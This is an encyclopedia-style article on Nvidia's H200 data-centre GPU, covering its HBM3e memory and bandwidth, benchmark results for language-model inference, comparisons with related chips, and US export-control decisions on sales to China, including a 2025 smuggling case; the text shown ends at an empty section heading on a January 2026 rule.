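# The Nvidia H200: its HBM3e memory, its use for language models and the dispute over selling it to China

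## The chip announced in November 2023 and delivered in 2024

The H200 is a data-centre processor that the American company Nvidia announced on 13 November 2023 and began delivering in April 2024. Buyers use it for scientific simulation and to train and run artificial intelligence models, especially the large language models behind chatbots. It is a revision of the H100, a 2022 chip from the same generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper. The H200 has the same computing part as the H100 but more and faster memory. A long dispute later arose in the United States over whether Nvidia should sell the chip to China.

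### GPUs, training and high-bandwidth memory

Nvidia released its first graphics processing unit (GPU), the GeForce 256, in 1999 to draw the pictures in computer games. Drawing them means repeating one simple calculation for a great many points on a screen, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has perhaps a few dozen larger, more versatile ones. *NVIDIA at SC23* (Smith 2023, AnandTech) lists 16,896 of the small units for the H100, along with 528 "tensor cores" that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Neural networks consist largely of such multiplications, which is why data centres adopted GPUs. A data-centre GPU sits in a server beside several others, and fast links between them let the group share the work of one large model.

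That work consists of training and inference. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares each word it predicts with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model to respond to a user's text, with the weights fixed. Both require moving the weights from the GPU's memory to its arithmetic units. When a model is writing an answer, this often takes longer than the arithmetic, so faster memory can mean faster answers.

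A GPU's memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from its memory each second, and high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is named for it. HBM uses DRAM, the same basic kind of memory chip found in other computers. Clarke's *SK Hynix begins volume production of 'best' HBM3E* describes how the manufacturer stacks these chips and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon and small metal bumps between the layers. The finished stack sits right beside the processor in the same package. This short distance makes a very wide connection practical, with 1,024 data lines per stack compared with 64 for a standard desktop memory module.

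The H200 uses HBM3e memory. SK hynix (2024), a South Korean manufacturer, calls HBM3e the extended version of HBM3 and counts it as the fifth generation of HBM, after HBM, HBM2, HBM2E and HBM3. Anyone who treats the "e" versions as improvements within a generation will count the same memory as a faster third generation.

### An H100 with different memory

The table compares the H200 with the two Nvidia data-centre GPUs that came before it. The figures are Smith's and apply to the SXM version, a module for large servers. Computing speed is in trillions of operations per second. "16-bit" and "8-bit" are the sizes of the numbers being processed, and a chip works faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

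| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | HBM2e | HBM3 | HBM3e |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 16-bit speed, without sparsity | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| 8-bit speed, without sparsity | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 700 W |

Nvidia's own specification table lists twice these speeds for the H200, 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8. Those higher figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. A model benefits only if half its weights are zero in a regular pattern, so the lower figures are safer for comparing chips.

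On the day of the announcement, Smith marked the H200's computing speeds with a question mark because Nvidia had not published them. He inferred them from a figure for a board of eight H200s, 32 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at 8 bits, which was the same as for eight H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Announces H200 GPU* (2023) makes the same inference, since eight H100s at 3,958 trillion operations per second each also reach roughly 32 petaflops. The exact product is 31.7 petaflops, slightly less than the "over 32" in Nvidia's announcement, and the speed without sparsity is half as high. Later sources confirm the inferred speeds. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page by a chip research firm, lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity for both GPUs. Both also use the same die, which Nvidia labels GH100 and which has 80 billion transistors and an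 area of 814 square millimetres.

Because power and connections also stayed the same, server makers could put the new GPU into machines they had designed for the old one. Nvidia sells a second version, the H200 NVL, for air-cooled servers with a lower power budget. It has the same memory but draws up to 600 W and computes about 16 per cent more slowly.

The original announcement could easily have led readers to overestimate the H200's improvement over the H100. Nvidia (2023) advertised "nearly double the capacity and 2.4x more bandwidth compared with its predecessor", but the predecessor it named was the A100, a chip from 2020. The 2.4 is correct for that comparison, since the H200 has a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s and the A100 has 2.0 TB/s. But a customer choosing a GPU in late 2023 would have been looking at the H100, which has 3.35 TB/s. That makes the ratio about 1.4, the figure Nvidia uses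 on its current product page. The capacity claim is the same for either chip because the A100 and H100 in the comparison both have 80 GB.

### How six stacks give 4.8 terabytes per second

The bandwidth follows from three numbers: how many stacks there are, how many data lines each has, and how many bits pass along one line in a second. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes. For the H200, with the line speed that Tom's Hardware reports, the sum is

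6 stacks × 1,024 lines × 6.25 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 4,800 gigabytes per second,

which is 4.8 TB/s. Smith confirms the width, 6,144 lines in all, though he put the speed at "roughly 6.5" gigabits. That would give 5.0 TB/s, so 6.25 is the better figure. The same sum for the H100 has five stacks at 5.24 gigabits and comes to 3.35 TB/s.

Only about half of the 43 per cent increase in bandwidth came from faster memory. The line speed rose by 19 per cent and the number of stacks by 20 per cent, and 1.19 times 1.20 is about 1.43. The H100 already had a place for a sixth stack, but Nvidia left it switched off, which, as Smith explains, allowed the company to sell packages in which one stack did not work.

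The H200 runs its HBM3e well below the memory's limit. Micron (2024), the American memory maker, rates its product at more than 9.2 gigabits per second per line, and six stacks at that speed would deliver about 7.1 TB/s. Smith's explanation is that Nvidia was fitting new memory to an existing chip, whose memory controllers (the circuits that manage the traffic) could not go so fast. The H200's 6.25 gigabits is slightly below even the 6.4 that Shilov (2024), in *SK Hynix Starts Mass Production of HBM3E*, gives for ordinary HBM3, so the change to HBM3e accounts for less of the H200's bandwidth than one might suppose.

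The H200's six 24 GB memory stacks hold 144 GB, but Nvidia offers only 141 GB. According to Smith, Nvidia holds the rest back "for yield reasons". Yield is the share of manufactured parts good enough to sell, and a small reserve means that a package with a minor memory fault can still be sold. HWCooling's *Hopper receives faster memory and a performance increase* offers a plausible guess about how this works. Each of the eight layers in a 24 GB stack holds 3 GB, exactly the missing amount, so Nvidia may be able to turn off one faulty layer after assembly. Nvidia has a strong motive to save such packages because, by the time a fault shows up, the memory is already attached to an expensive processor.

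### Whether it was the first with HBM3e

Nvidia called the H200 "the first GPU to offer HBM3e". Three months earlier, on 8 August 2023, Nvidia (2023) had made a similar claim for a new version of its GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip, with "the world's first HBM3e processor". A GH200 joins a Hopper GPU to a Grace CPU, which has 72 cores and its own 480 GB of ordinary memory. VentureBeat's *Nvidia set to hop AI forward with next gen Grace Hopper Superchip* had already reported Nvidia vice president Ian Buck's promise of 141 GB of HBM3e, the same unusual capacity as the H200's.

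The two claims are only just compatible. CRN's *Nvidia's H200 GPU To One-Up H100 With 141GB Of HBM3e* (2023) identifies the GPU inside the new GH200 as the H200, so Nvidia had announced the component in August as half of a larger module and named it separately in November. Nvidia expected systems with either product in the second quarter of 2024. CRN also reported that two cloud companies, Lambda and Vultr, were offering early access to the second-generation GH200 in November 2023, months earlier. But Smith said the same day that no HBM3e would ship until the next year, so those machines more likely had the older memory. The claim holds against other companies. As late as September 2024, *NVIDIA's Data Center Business Fuels Explosive Growth in FY2Q25 Revenue* (2024), by the market research firm TrendForce, described the H200 as the first GPU with eight-layer HBM3e stacks.

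The memory makers were also competing to bring HBM3e to market. Micron announced volume production on 26 February 2024 and said its 24 GB, eight-layer stacks would go into the H200. SK hynix followed on 18 March, saying it would deliver to "a customer" from the end of the month; KED Global's *SK Hynix mass-produces HBM3E chip to supply Nvidia* (2024) identified the customer as Nvidia. SK hynix described itself as the first provider of HBM3e, but Shilov counted it as the second company to announce mass production. According to TrendForce, Micron's HBM3e went mainly into the H200. SK hynix divided its output between the H200 and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and Samsung qualified later in 2024.

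On 6 December 2023, before the H200 reached customers, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, AMD (2023), launched the MI300X with 192 GB of memory and 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth. That is 36 per cent more memory than the H200 has and about 11 per cent more bandwidth. The MI300X uses HBM3 at only 5.2 gigabits per second per line, but it has eight stacks where the H200 has six (8 × 1,024 × 5.2 ÷ 8 gives 5,325 gigabytes per second). The MI300X data sheet lists 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, about a third more than the H200, and a maximum power of 750 W.

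These are theoretical peaks, and how much of a peak a user gets depends on software. In AMD's own speed test at the launch, eight MI300Xs produced up to 1.6 times as much text per second as eight H100s when running BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The test did not include the H200, which AMD could not yet buy. AMD also claimed that the MI300X was the only GPU on the market able to run a model of 70 billion weights by itself. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 140 GB. That leaves ample room in the MI300X's 192 GB and almost none in the H200's 141 GB, and it is too much for the H100's 80 GB.

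### Deliveries, sales and known users

The first publicized delivery of an H200 system was to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 24 April 2024, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a photograph of himself with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had brought the machine in person. In the post, which ITC.ua's *NVIDIA CEO worked as a courier* reproduces, Brockman called it the first DGX H200 in the world and quoted Huang's dedication, "to advance AI, computing, and humanity". According to Nvidia, Huang had also delivered the first DGX to OpenAI in 2016.

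The DGX H200 is a complete Nvidia server containing eight H200 GPUs, the links between them, CPUs, storage and network connections. VentureBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang personally delivers first DGX H200 to OpenAI* describes it as a processor, which is a common mistake. The eight GPUs together have 1.1 TB of high-bandwidth memory. Other manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro, build comparable servers around the HGX H200, a board that carries four or eight of the GPUs.

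Most users rent H200s from cloud companies. When Nvidia announced the chip, it said Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle would be the first large cloud companies to offer it, along with three smaller ones, CoreWeave, Lambda and Vultr. On 20 November 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that customers could now rent H200s from Amazon, CoreWeave and Microsoft, and that Google and Oracle would follow soon, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

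Nvidia began to increase H200 shipments in its second fiscal quarter, which ended in July 2024. On the same call, Kress said that H200 sales rose to "double-digit billions" in the third quarter, the fastest product ramp in the company's history. She did not give an exact sum or the number of chips sold. Double-digit billions means at least $10 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $30.8 billion, so the H200 brought in roughly a third of that revenue or more within about half a year of the first delivery.

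In 2023 Smith had expected the H200 to be harder to make than the H100, because it needs all six memory stacks in working order, and probably to sell in smaller numbers. By September 2024 TrendForce was forecasting that the H200 would take over as Nvidia's main product while the H100 faded out, and Kress's figures fit that forecast. Some of the demand may have come from customers who did not want to wait for Blackwell. Blackwell was in production by then, but Kress described demand for it as far above supply, while customers could get an H200 at once and fit it into existing servers.

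It is harder to tell who used the H200s, and for what. Cloud companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre sales in that quarter, and Nvidia's accounts do not list their customers. Kress mentioned Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, but only as a cluster of 100,000 "Hopper" GPUs, a term that also covers the H100. OpenAI certainly received one server, which VentureBeat connected with the development of GPT-5, though Brockman's post contains nothing about its purpose.

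The French developer Mistral AI has been more exact. Its December 2025 announcement of a family of models, *Mistral 3*, states that the company trained the largest, Mistral Large 3, from scratch on 3,000 H200s, although Nvidia had promoted the chip mostly with inference figures. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. Stored at one byte each, the weights take up 675 GB, which is slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s but well within the 1,128 GB in one with eight H200s.

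## Why faster memory speeds up language models, and what tests found

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Most of the H200's advantage over the H100 appears in decode.

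### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

During prefill, the GPU fetches a block of weights from memory and uses it for every token in the prompt, perhaps thousands. During decode, there is only one new token per user. The GPU fetches all the weights, uses each for one multiplication and one addition, and then has to fetch them all again for the next token. It cannot keep them on the processor because the H100 variant in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) has only 60 MB of shared on-chip cache, while a large model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

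Operators reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch. Reading the weights once then produces one token for each user, though each may wait slightly longer for it.

The model also has to refer back to the earlier text. For every token, each layer computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses to find and retrieve relevant information when it processes later tokens. The GPU stores them in memory as the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own. So, as Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a bigger batch lets more conversations share each read of the weights, but the GPU still has to read each conversation's cache separately.

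### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. Every GPU has a balance point, its computing speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, reading takes longer than calculating and the bandwidth sets the pace; above it, the arithmetic does. With the 16-bit speeds and bandwidths given earlier, the balance points are

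H100: 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 operations per byte

H200: 989 ÷ 4.8 = 206 operations per byte.

A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so the intensity of decode roughly equals the number of users in the batch. For one user it is about 1, which leaves more than 99 per cent of either chip's computing power idle. Prefill for a 2,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 2,000, far above both chips' balance points. Real models don't match these figures exactly, but *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

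Because its balance point is lower, the H200 can use all its arithmetic units with about 206 users, while the H100 needs 295. Both numbers would be higher if they included the KV caches. Switching to 8-bit weights does not change them, because it halves the bytes and doubles the computing speed.

### Llama 2 70B on a single GPU

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 70 GB, so they fit on one H100 or one H200. At full memory bandwidth, reading all the weights once takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 14.6 on the H200. A lone user gets one token per reading, so at most 48 tokens per second on the H100 and 69 on the H200. The 140 billion operations needed to compute each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds.

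Actual speeds are lower than memory bandwidth alone would allow. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. With one of these models and 2,048 tokens of text, an H100 reached only 27 per cent of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a small GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached 81 per cent. One cause is that the server's CPU must start many small programs on the GPU for every token, and faster memory does not shorten that work. When Chen recorded the sequence of programs and had the GPU replay it, the H100 ran 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent. The H100 would still have reached only about a third of its peak bandwidth, so there must be other causes. Chen did not test an H200, but a lone user of a small model should probably expect less than the 43 per cent improvement.

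Servers with many users may do better. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) sets typical performance at 43 per cent of the bandwidth limit, based on six public measurements of Hopper GPUs. With that value, its model predicted 12 of 13 further measurements, all on H200s, to within a factor of two.

Capacity can matter more than bandwidth. After loading the weights, an H100 has about 10 GB left for KV caches and an H200 about 71 GB. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs

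2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 tokens × 2 bytes = 1.34 GB.

| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit weights | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights | 20.9 ms | 14.6 ms |
| Ceiling for one user | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |
| Memory left for KV caches | 10 GB | 71 GB |
| Conversations of 4,096 tokens | 7 | 52 |
| Ceiling for all of them together | 295 tokens/s | 1,786 tokens/s |

The last row counts the time to read the caches as well as the weights. By this calculation, a full H200 has only 1.43 times the bandwidth of a full H100 but produces six times as much text, because it serves 52 users instead of seven each time it reads the weights. Each user gets at most 34 tokens per second, compared with 42 on the H100.

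An operator with H100s can split the model between two of them. That leaves 90 GB for caches, enough for 67 conversations, or about 33 per GPU. The two chips then have to exchange intermediate results at every layer, which takes time, but most of the sixfold difference disappears. A benchmark result therefore depends heavily on how the tester set up the H100.

### Nvidia's figures and MLPerf

When Nvidia announced the H200, it promised that the chip would run Llama 2 70B nearly twice as fast as the H100. The figure was 1.9 times, for one GPU of each kind with prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128, according to footnotes on Nvidia's product page. The H100 handled eight requests at a time and the H200 handled 32. Eight requests of that length need nearly 6 GB of cache, which fits in the 10 GB available for it on the H100, but 32 need about 23 GB, which does not.

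At theoretical speeds and with these batch sizes, each request's share of decode would take 360 milliseconds on the H100 and 77 on the H200, which makes the H200 almost five times as fast at decode. The overall speedup is smaller because the prompts were 16 times as long as the answers, and prefill would take about 145 milliseconds per request on either chip. With prefill included, the H200 would be 2.3 times as fast, not far from Nvidia's figure of 1.9.

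Nvidia's other figure, a speedup of 1.6 times for GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, compares eight H200s with eight H100s on prompts of 80 tokens and answers of 200. The H200s again ran the larger batch, 128 requests against 64, but it is less clear here that the H100s needed the smaller one. By the same formula, the cache for 128 requests this short takes about 170 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which should hold both the cache and the weights, even if the weights are stored at 16 bits and take up 350 GB.

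The H200 first appeared in MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark with common rules, in March 2024. On Llama 2 70B it was up to 28 per cent faster than the H100 at the same 700 W, according to Nvidia. Nvidia also entered H200s with special cooling that let them draw 1,000 W, and these were 43 to 45 per cent faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT* reported the 45 per cent gain and a total of 31,712 tokens per second, but a good deal of that gain came from the extra power.

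Nvidia gives two reasons for the gain at 700 W. The H200 could hold the whole model, which avoided communication between GPUs, and its bandwidth kept the arithmetic units busier. These units became so busy that arithmetic limited the speed instead of memory, which explains why more power helped.

The gap was wider in the next MLPerf round, a few months later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results* lists 4,016 tokens per second per GPU for a server with eight H200s and 2,675 for one with four H100s, a difference of 50 per cent. Software was changing the results as much as hardware. AIwire (2025) reported that by April 2025 the H100's throughput on this test had risen by half in a year.

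### Independent measurements

Since October 2025, SemiAnalysis has run a public benchmark that it repeats as the software changes. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the method. The tests vary the number of simultaneous requests and record both the total output per GPU and the speed each user sees, because an operator can always raise one by lowering the other. SemiAnalysis designed the benchmark independently, but Nvidia and AMD supplied some of the hardware and helped tune the software.

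The results below are from 2026, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Total speeds are in tokens per second per GPU and evidently include prompt tokens.

| Model and weight format | Speed per user (tokens/s) | H100 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 38 | 1,848 | 3,310 | 1.8 |
| | 58 | 1,171 | 2,516 | 2.1 |
| | 78 | 877 | 1,864 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss 120B, 4-bit | 90 | 6,362 | 6,798 | 1.07 |
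| | 143 | 4,148 | 4,618 | 1.11 |
| | 197 | 2,636 | 2,945 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | 45 | 739 | 1,773 | 2.4 |
| | 71 | 281 | 974 | 3.5 |
| | 97 | 154 | 758 | 4.9 |

SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* supports Nvidia's claim of "nearly doubling" for a model the size of Llama 2 70B. With a 16-bit cache, a 9,000-token request needs about 3 GB, so an H100 has room for three requests and an H200 for 23. SemiAnalysis estimates that at 38 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 18 cents on the H100 and 10 cents on the H200.

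With OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, the H200's lead on the SemiAnalysis test shrinks to between 7 and 12 per cent, well below the difference in bandwidth. The model takes up only about 60 GB in its 4-bit format. It is also a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so the chip has less to read from memory and fixed delays of the kind Chen measured probably take up a larger share of the time.

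DeepSeek R1 is also a mixture of experts, but all 671 billion of its weights have to be in memory. At 8 bits, they slightly exceed the memory of a server with eight H100s, as do those of Mistral Large 3. The operator therefore needs a second server, and the connection between servers is much slower than the links inside one. SemiAnalysis lists 450 GB per second for the links inside an H200 server and 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second for the network outside it. This difference helps explain the largest ratios in the table. Those ratios are also the least certain, because SemiAnalysis warns that its per-GPU figures for setups that assign prefill and decode to different GPUs are not directly comparable with those for ordinary setups.

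*Blackwell Dominates*, by the GPU rental company CloudRift, shows the effect of long texts most clearly. It compares servers with eight GPUs running the model GLM-4.6 with 8-bit weights. At 2,000 tokens of context, the H200s produced 10,449 tokens per second and the H100s 7,816, a ratio of 1.3. At 16,000 tokens, both were slower, but the ratio rose to 2.0 (5,588 against 2,834).

The H200 can also save electricity. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that it consistently used less energy per token than the H100 when running dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, the difference varied with the model and the request.

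### Where the H200 gains little

The H200's faster memory makes almost no difference to a user who submits a long document and wants a one-word answer. The wait for the first token is mainly prefill, the processing of the prompt, which is limited by arithmetic speed. The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed, so Verda, a cloud company, expects this wait to be about the same on both. Faster memory also helps little with very large batches of short requests. Above about 295 requests at a time, arithmetic speed also limits decode, the generation of the answer, on both chips.

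Training resembles prefill, since the model processes whole passages at once. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the supercomputing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, found the H200 13 per cent faster than the H100 at training Llama 3 8B and 10 per cent faster at running it. Even these small gains probably overstate the H200's advantage, because the centre's H100s were an unusual version with 94 GB of memory and a bandwidth of only 2.4 TB/s, half the H200's. Some image models gained more. The H200 trained ResNet-50, an older image classifier, 45 per cent faster.

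The Erlangen tests also varied the power limit. At 700 W the H200 led on every task, but at 300 W the H100 was 17 per cent faster at running Llama 3 8B. Perhaps the H200's memory takes a larger share of the power when the limit is low, leaving less for computation. A data centre that caps its GPUs far below their maximum power might therefore lose speed by upgrading from the H100 to the H200.

### Beside Blackwell and Rubin

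Nvidia has since released two newer GPU generations, Blackwell and Rubin. The table adds the B200, which is a Blackwell chip, and the Rubin GPU. The balance points are for arithmetic without sparsity, and the last column repeats the calculation for a single user of Llama 2 70B.

| | Memory | Bandwidth | Balance point, 16-bit | Balance point, 8-bit | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
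| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 591 | 48 tokens/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 | 412 | 69 tokens/s |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | about 280 | about 560 | 114 tokens/s |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | about 210 | about 910 | 274 tokens/s |

The B200's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Its 8-bit computing speed is based on SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*, which puts it at 2.27 times the H200's. Its 16-bit speed is assumed to be half its 8-bit speed. Nvidia lists totals for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 4,000 trillion operations per second per GPU at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits.

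Nvidia advertised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin in February 2026 and lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s in September without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The capacity stayed the same. Rubin is already in mass production. Nvidia's Ian Buck said on 1 December that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month.

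At 16 bits, Rubin has almost the same ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth as the H200. But operators increasingly run models at 8 or 4 bits, and at those precisions Nvidia has increased computing speed much faster than bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, Rubin needs a batch of more than 450 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, over twice as many as the H200.

Bandwidth explains only part of the newer chips' lead. The B200 has 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth, but SemiAnalysis measured about twice the throughput on Llama 3.3 70B. The B200 was more than five times as fast on gpt-oss 120B. That model's weights are in a 4-bit format, and the B200, unlike the H200, can do 4-bit arithmetic.

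Researchers who study inference hardware mostly agree that memory is the main constraint on decode. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) note that the 64-bit computing speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing. They also argue that the delay in passing small messages between chips now matters more than the bandwidth of the links, which is another reason to fit models on few GPUs.

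Researchers agree less about the remedy. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes decode processors such as Groq's, which keep their data in fast on-chip memory on the principle that a watt used for bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. Ma and Patterson's objection to such designs is that large models soon outgrew on-chip memory, and that Groq and its competitor Cerebras both had to add external memory later. They would rather stack flash memory like HBM, which would provide about ten times the capacity. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold the fixed weights but not the constantly changing KV cache.

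Adding more HBM has become expensive. Ma and Patterson estimate that its price per gigabyte rose by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper until the general shortage of 2026. That shortage may even reverse the trend towards larger memories that the H200 began within its own generation. In August 2026, Li reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia was testing versions of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory than planned, which could mean that developers need more GPUs for each large model.

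## How US policy moved from a ban to conditional licences

The United States has never allowed unrestricted sales of the H200 to China. When Nvidia announced the chip in November 2023, export rules already covered chips this powerful, and exporters who applied for a licence could expect to be refused. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, began considering applications under a long list of conditions.

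### How the rules measure a chip

In 2022, the US government told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. A few weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first general rule on such sales. The rule covered chips that combined high computing power with a data rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS said it was concerned that China uses advanced computers for military planning, signals intelligence and the design of weapons, including nuclear ones, and repeated this concern in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the licensing policy as a presumption of denial, which means that BIS normally refuses licences.

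Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which had the computing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links. BIS responded in October 2023 by removing link speed from the test, as the National Law Review reported. It also introduced a new measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP), because exporters had complained that the old one did not define an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

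TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length of the numbers in bits.

The 2 is there because chip makers count each multiplication and addition as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include it, so for the H200, without sparsity, the calculation is

989 × 16 = 15,824.

At 8 bits the result is almost the same (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

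A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. The A100's TPP is 4,992 (312 × 16), just over the limit, and the H200's is 3.3 times the limit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the H200 at "almost 10x" the limit. That figure matches only a lower limit of 1,600, which applies to chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The H200's density is about 19, so it is over both limits.

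### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China around the 2023 limits, which did not cover memory bandwidth. The H20 is a Hopper chip with most of its computing power removed. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its die of 814 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 2.9. The lower tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the performance density is 3.2 or more, so the H20 fell just outside this tier. But its memory bandwidth is 4.0 TB/s, 19 per cent more than the H100's.

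The last two rows of the table repeat the earlier calculations for Llama 2 70B with 8-bit weights, at theoretical speeds.

| | H20 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 6.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 |
| Time to process a prompt of about 2,000 tokens | 969 ms | 145 ms | 6.7 |
| Ceiling for one user | 57 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s | 1.2 |

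How much China gains from the H200 depends on the task. For training and for reading long prompts, one H200 does the work of almost seven H20s. It is only slightly better at writing an answer to a single user, because that depends on bandwidth, and the H20 would even beat the H100 at this task. The gap widens again with large batches, because the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 206. Khan and colleagues call the H200 "almost 6x as powerful", which may describe the increase over the H20 rather than the ratio between the two chips.

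In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, although the chip met the published limits. It later reversed the decision in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* dates the reversal to July, while *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts it four months after the ban, in August. The government probably announced its decision in July and issued the first licences in August. Khan and colleagues report that by December the government had approved only limited quantities and Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports.

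### The events of 8 December 2025

In November 2025 President Trump ruled out selling China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On 8 December he announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" there, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the United States. He said this would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

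The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling H100s and H200s to China (The Washington Times, 2025). The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

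Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries bought GPUs by pretending that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. It also alleges that workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. The complaint against Yuan alleges that he recruited people to inspect the relabelled GPUs and told them not to mention China.

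The Justice Department's announcement came just as the president was agreeing to allow sales of such chips to China, which was awkward for the government. In it, Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for the district, said that the country controlling such chips "will control AI technology".

### The rule of January 2026

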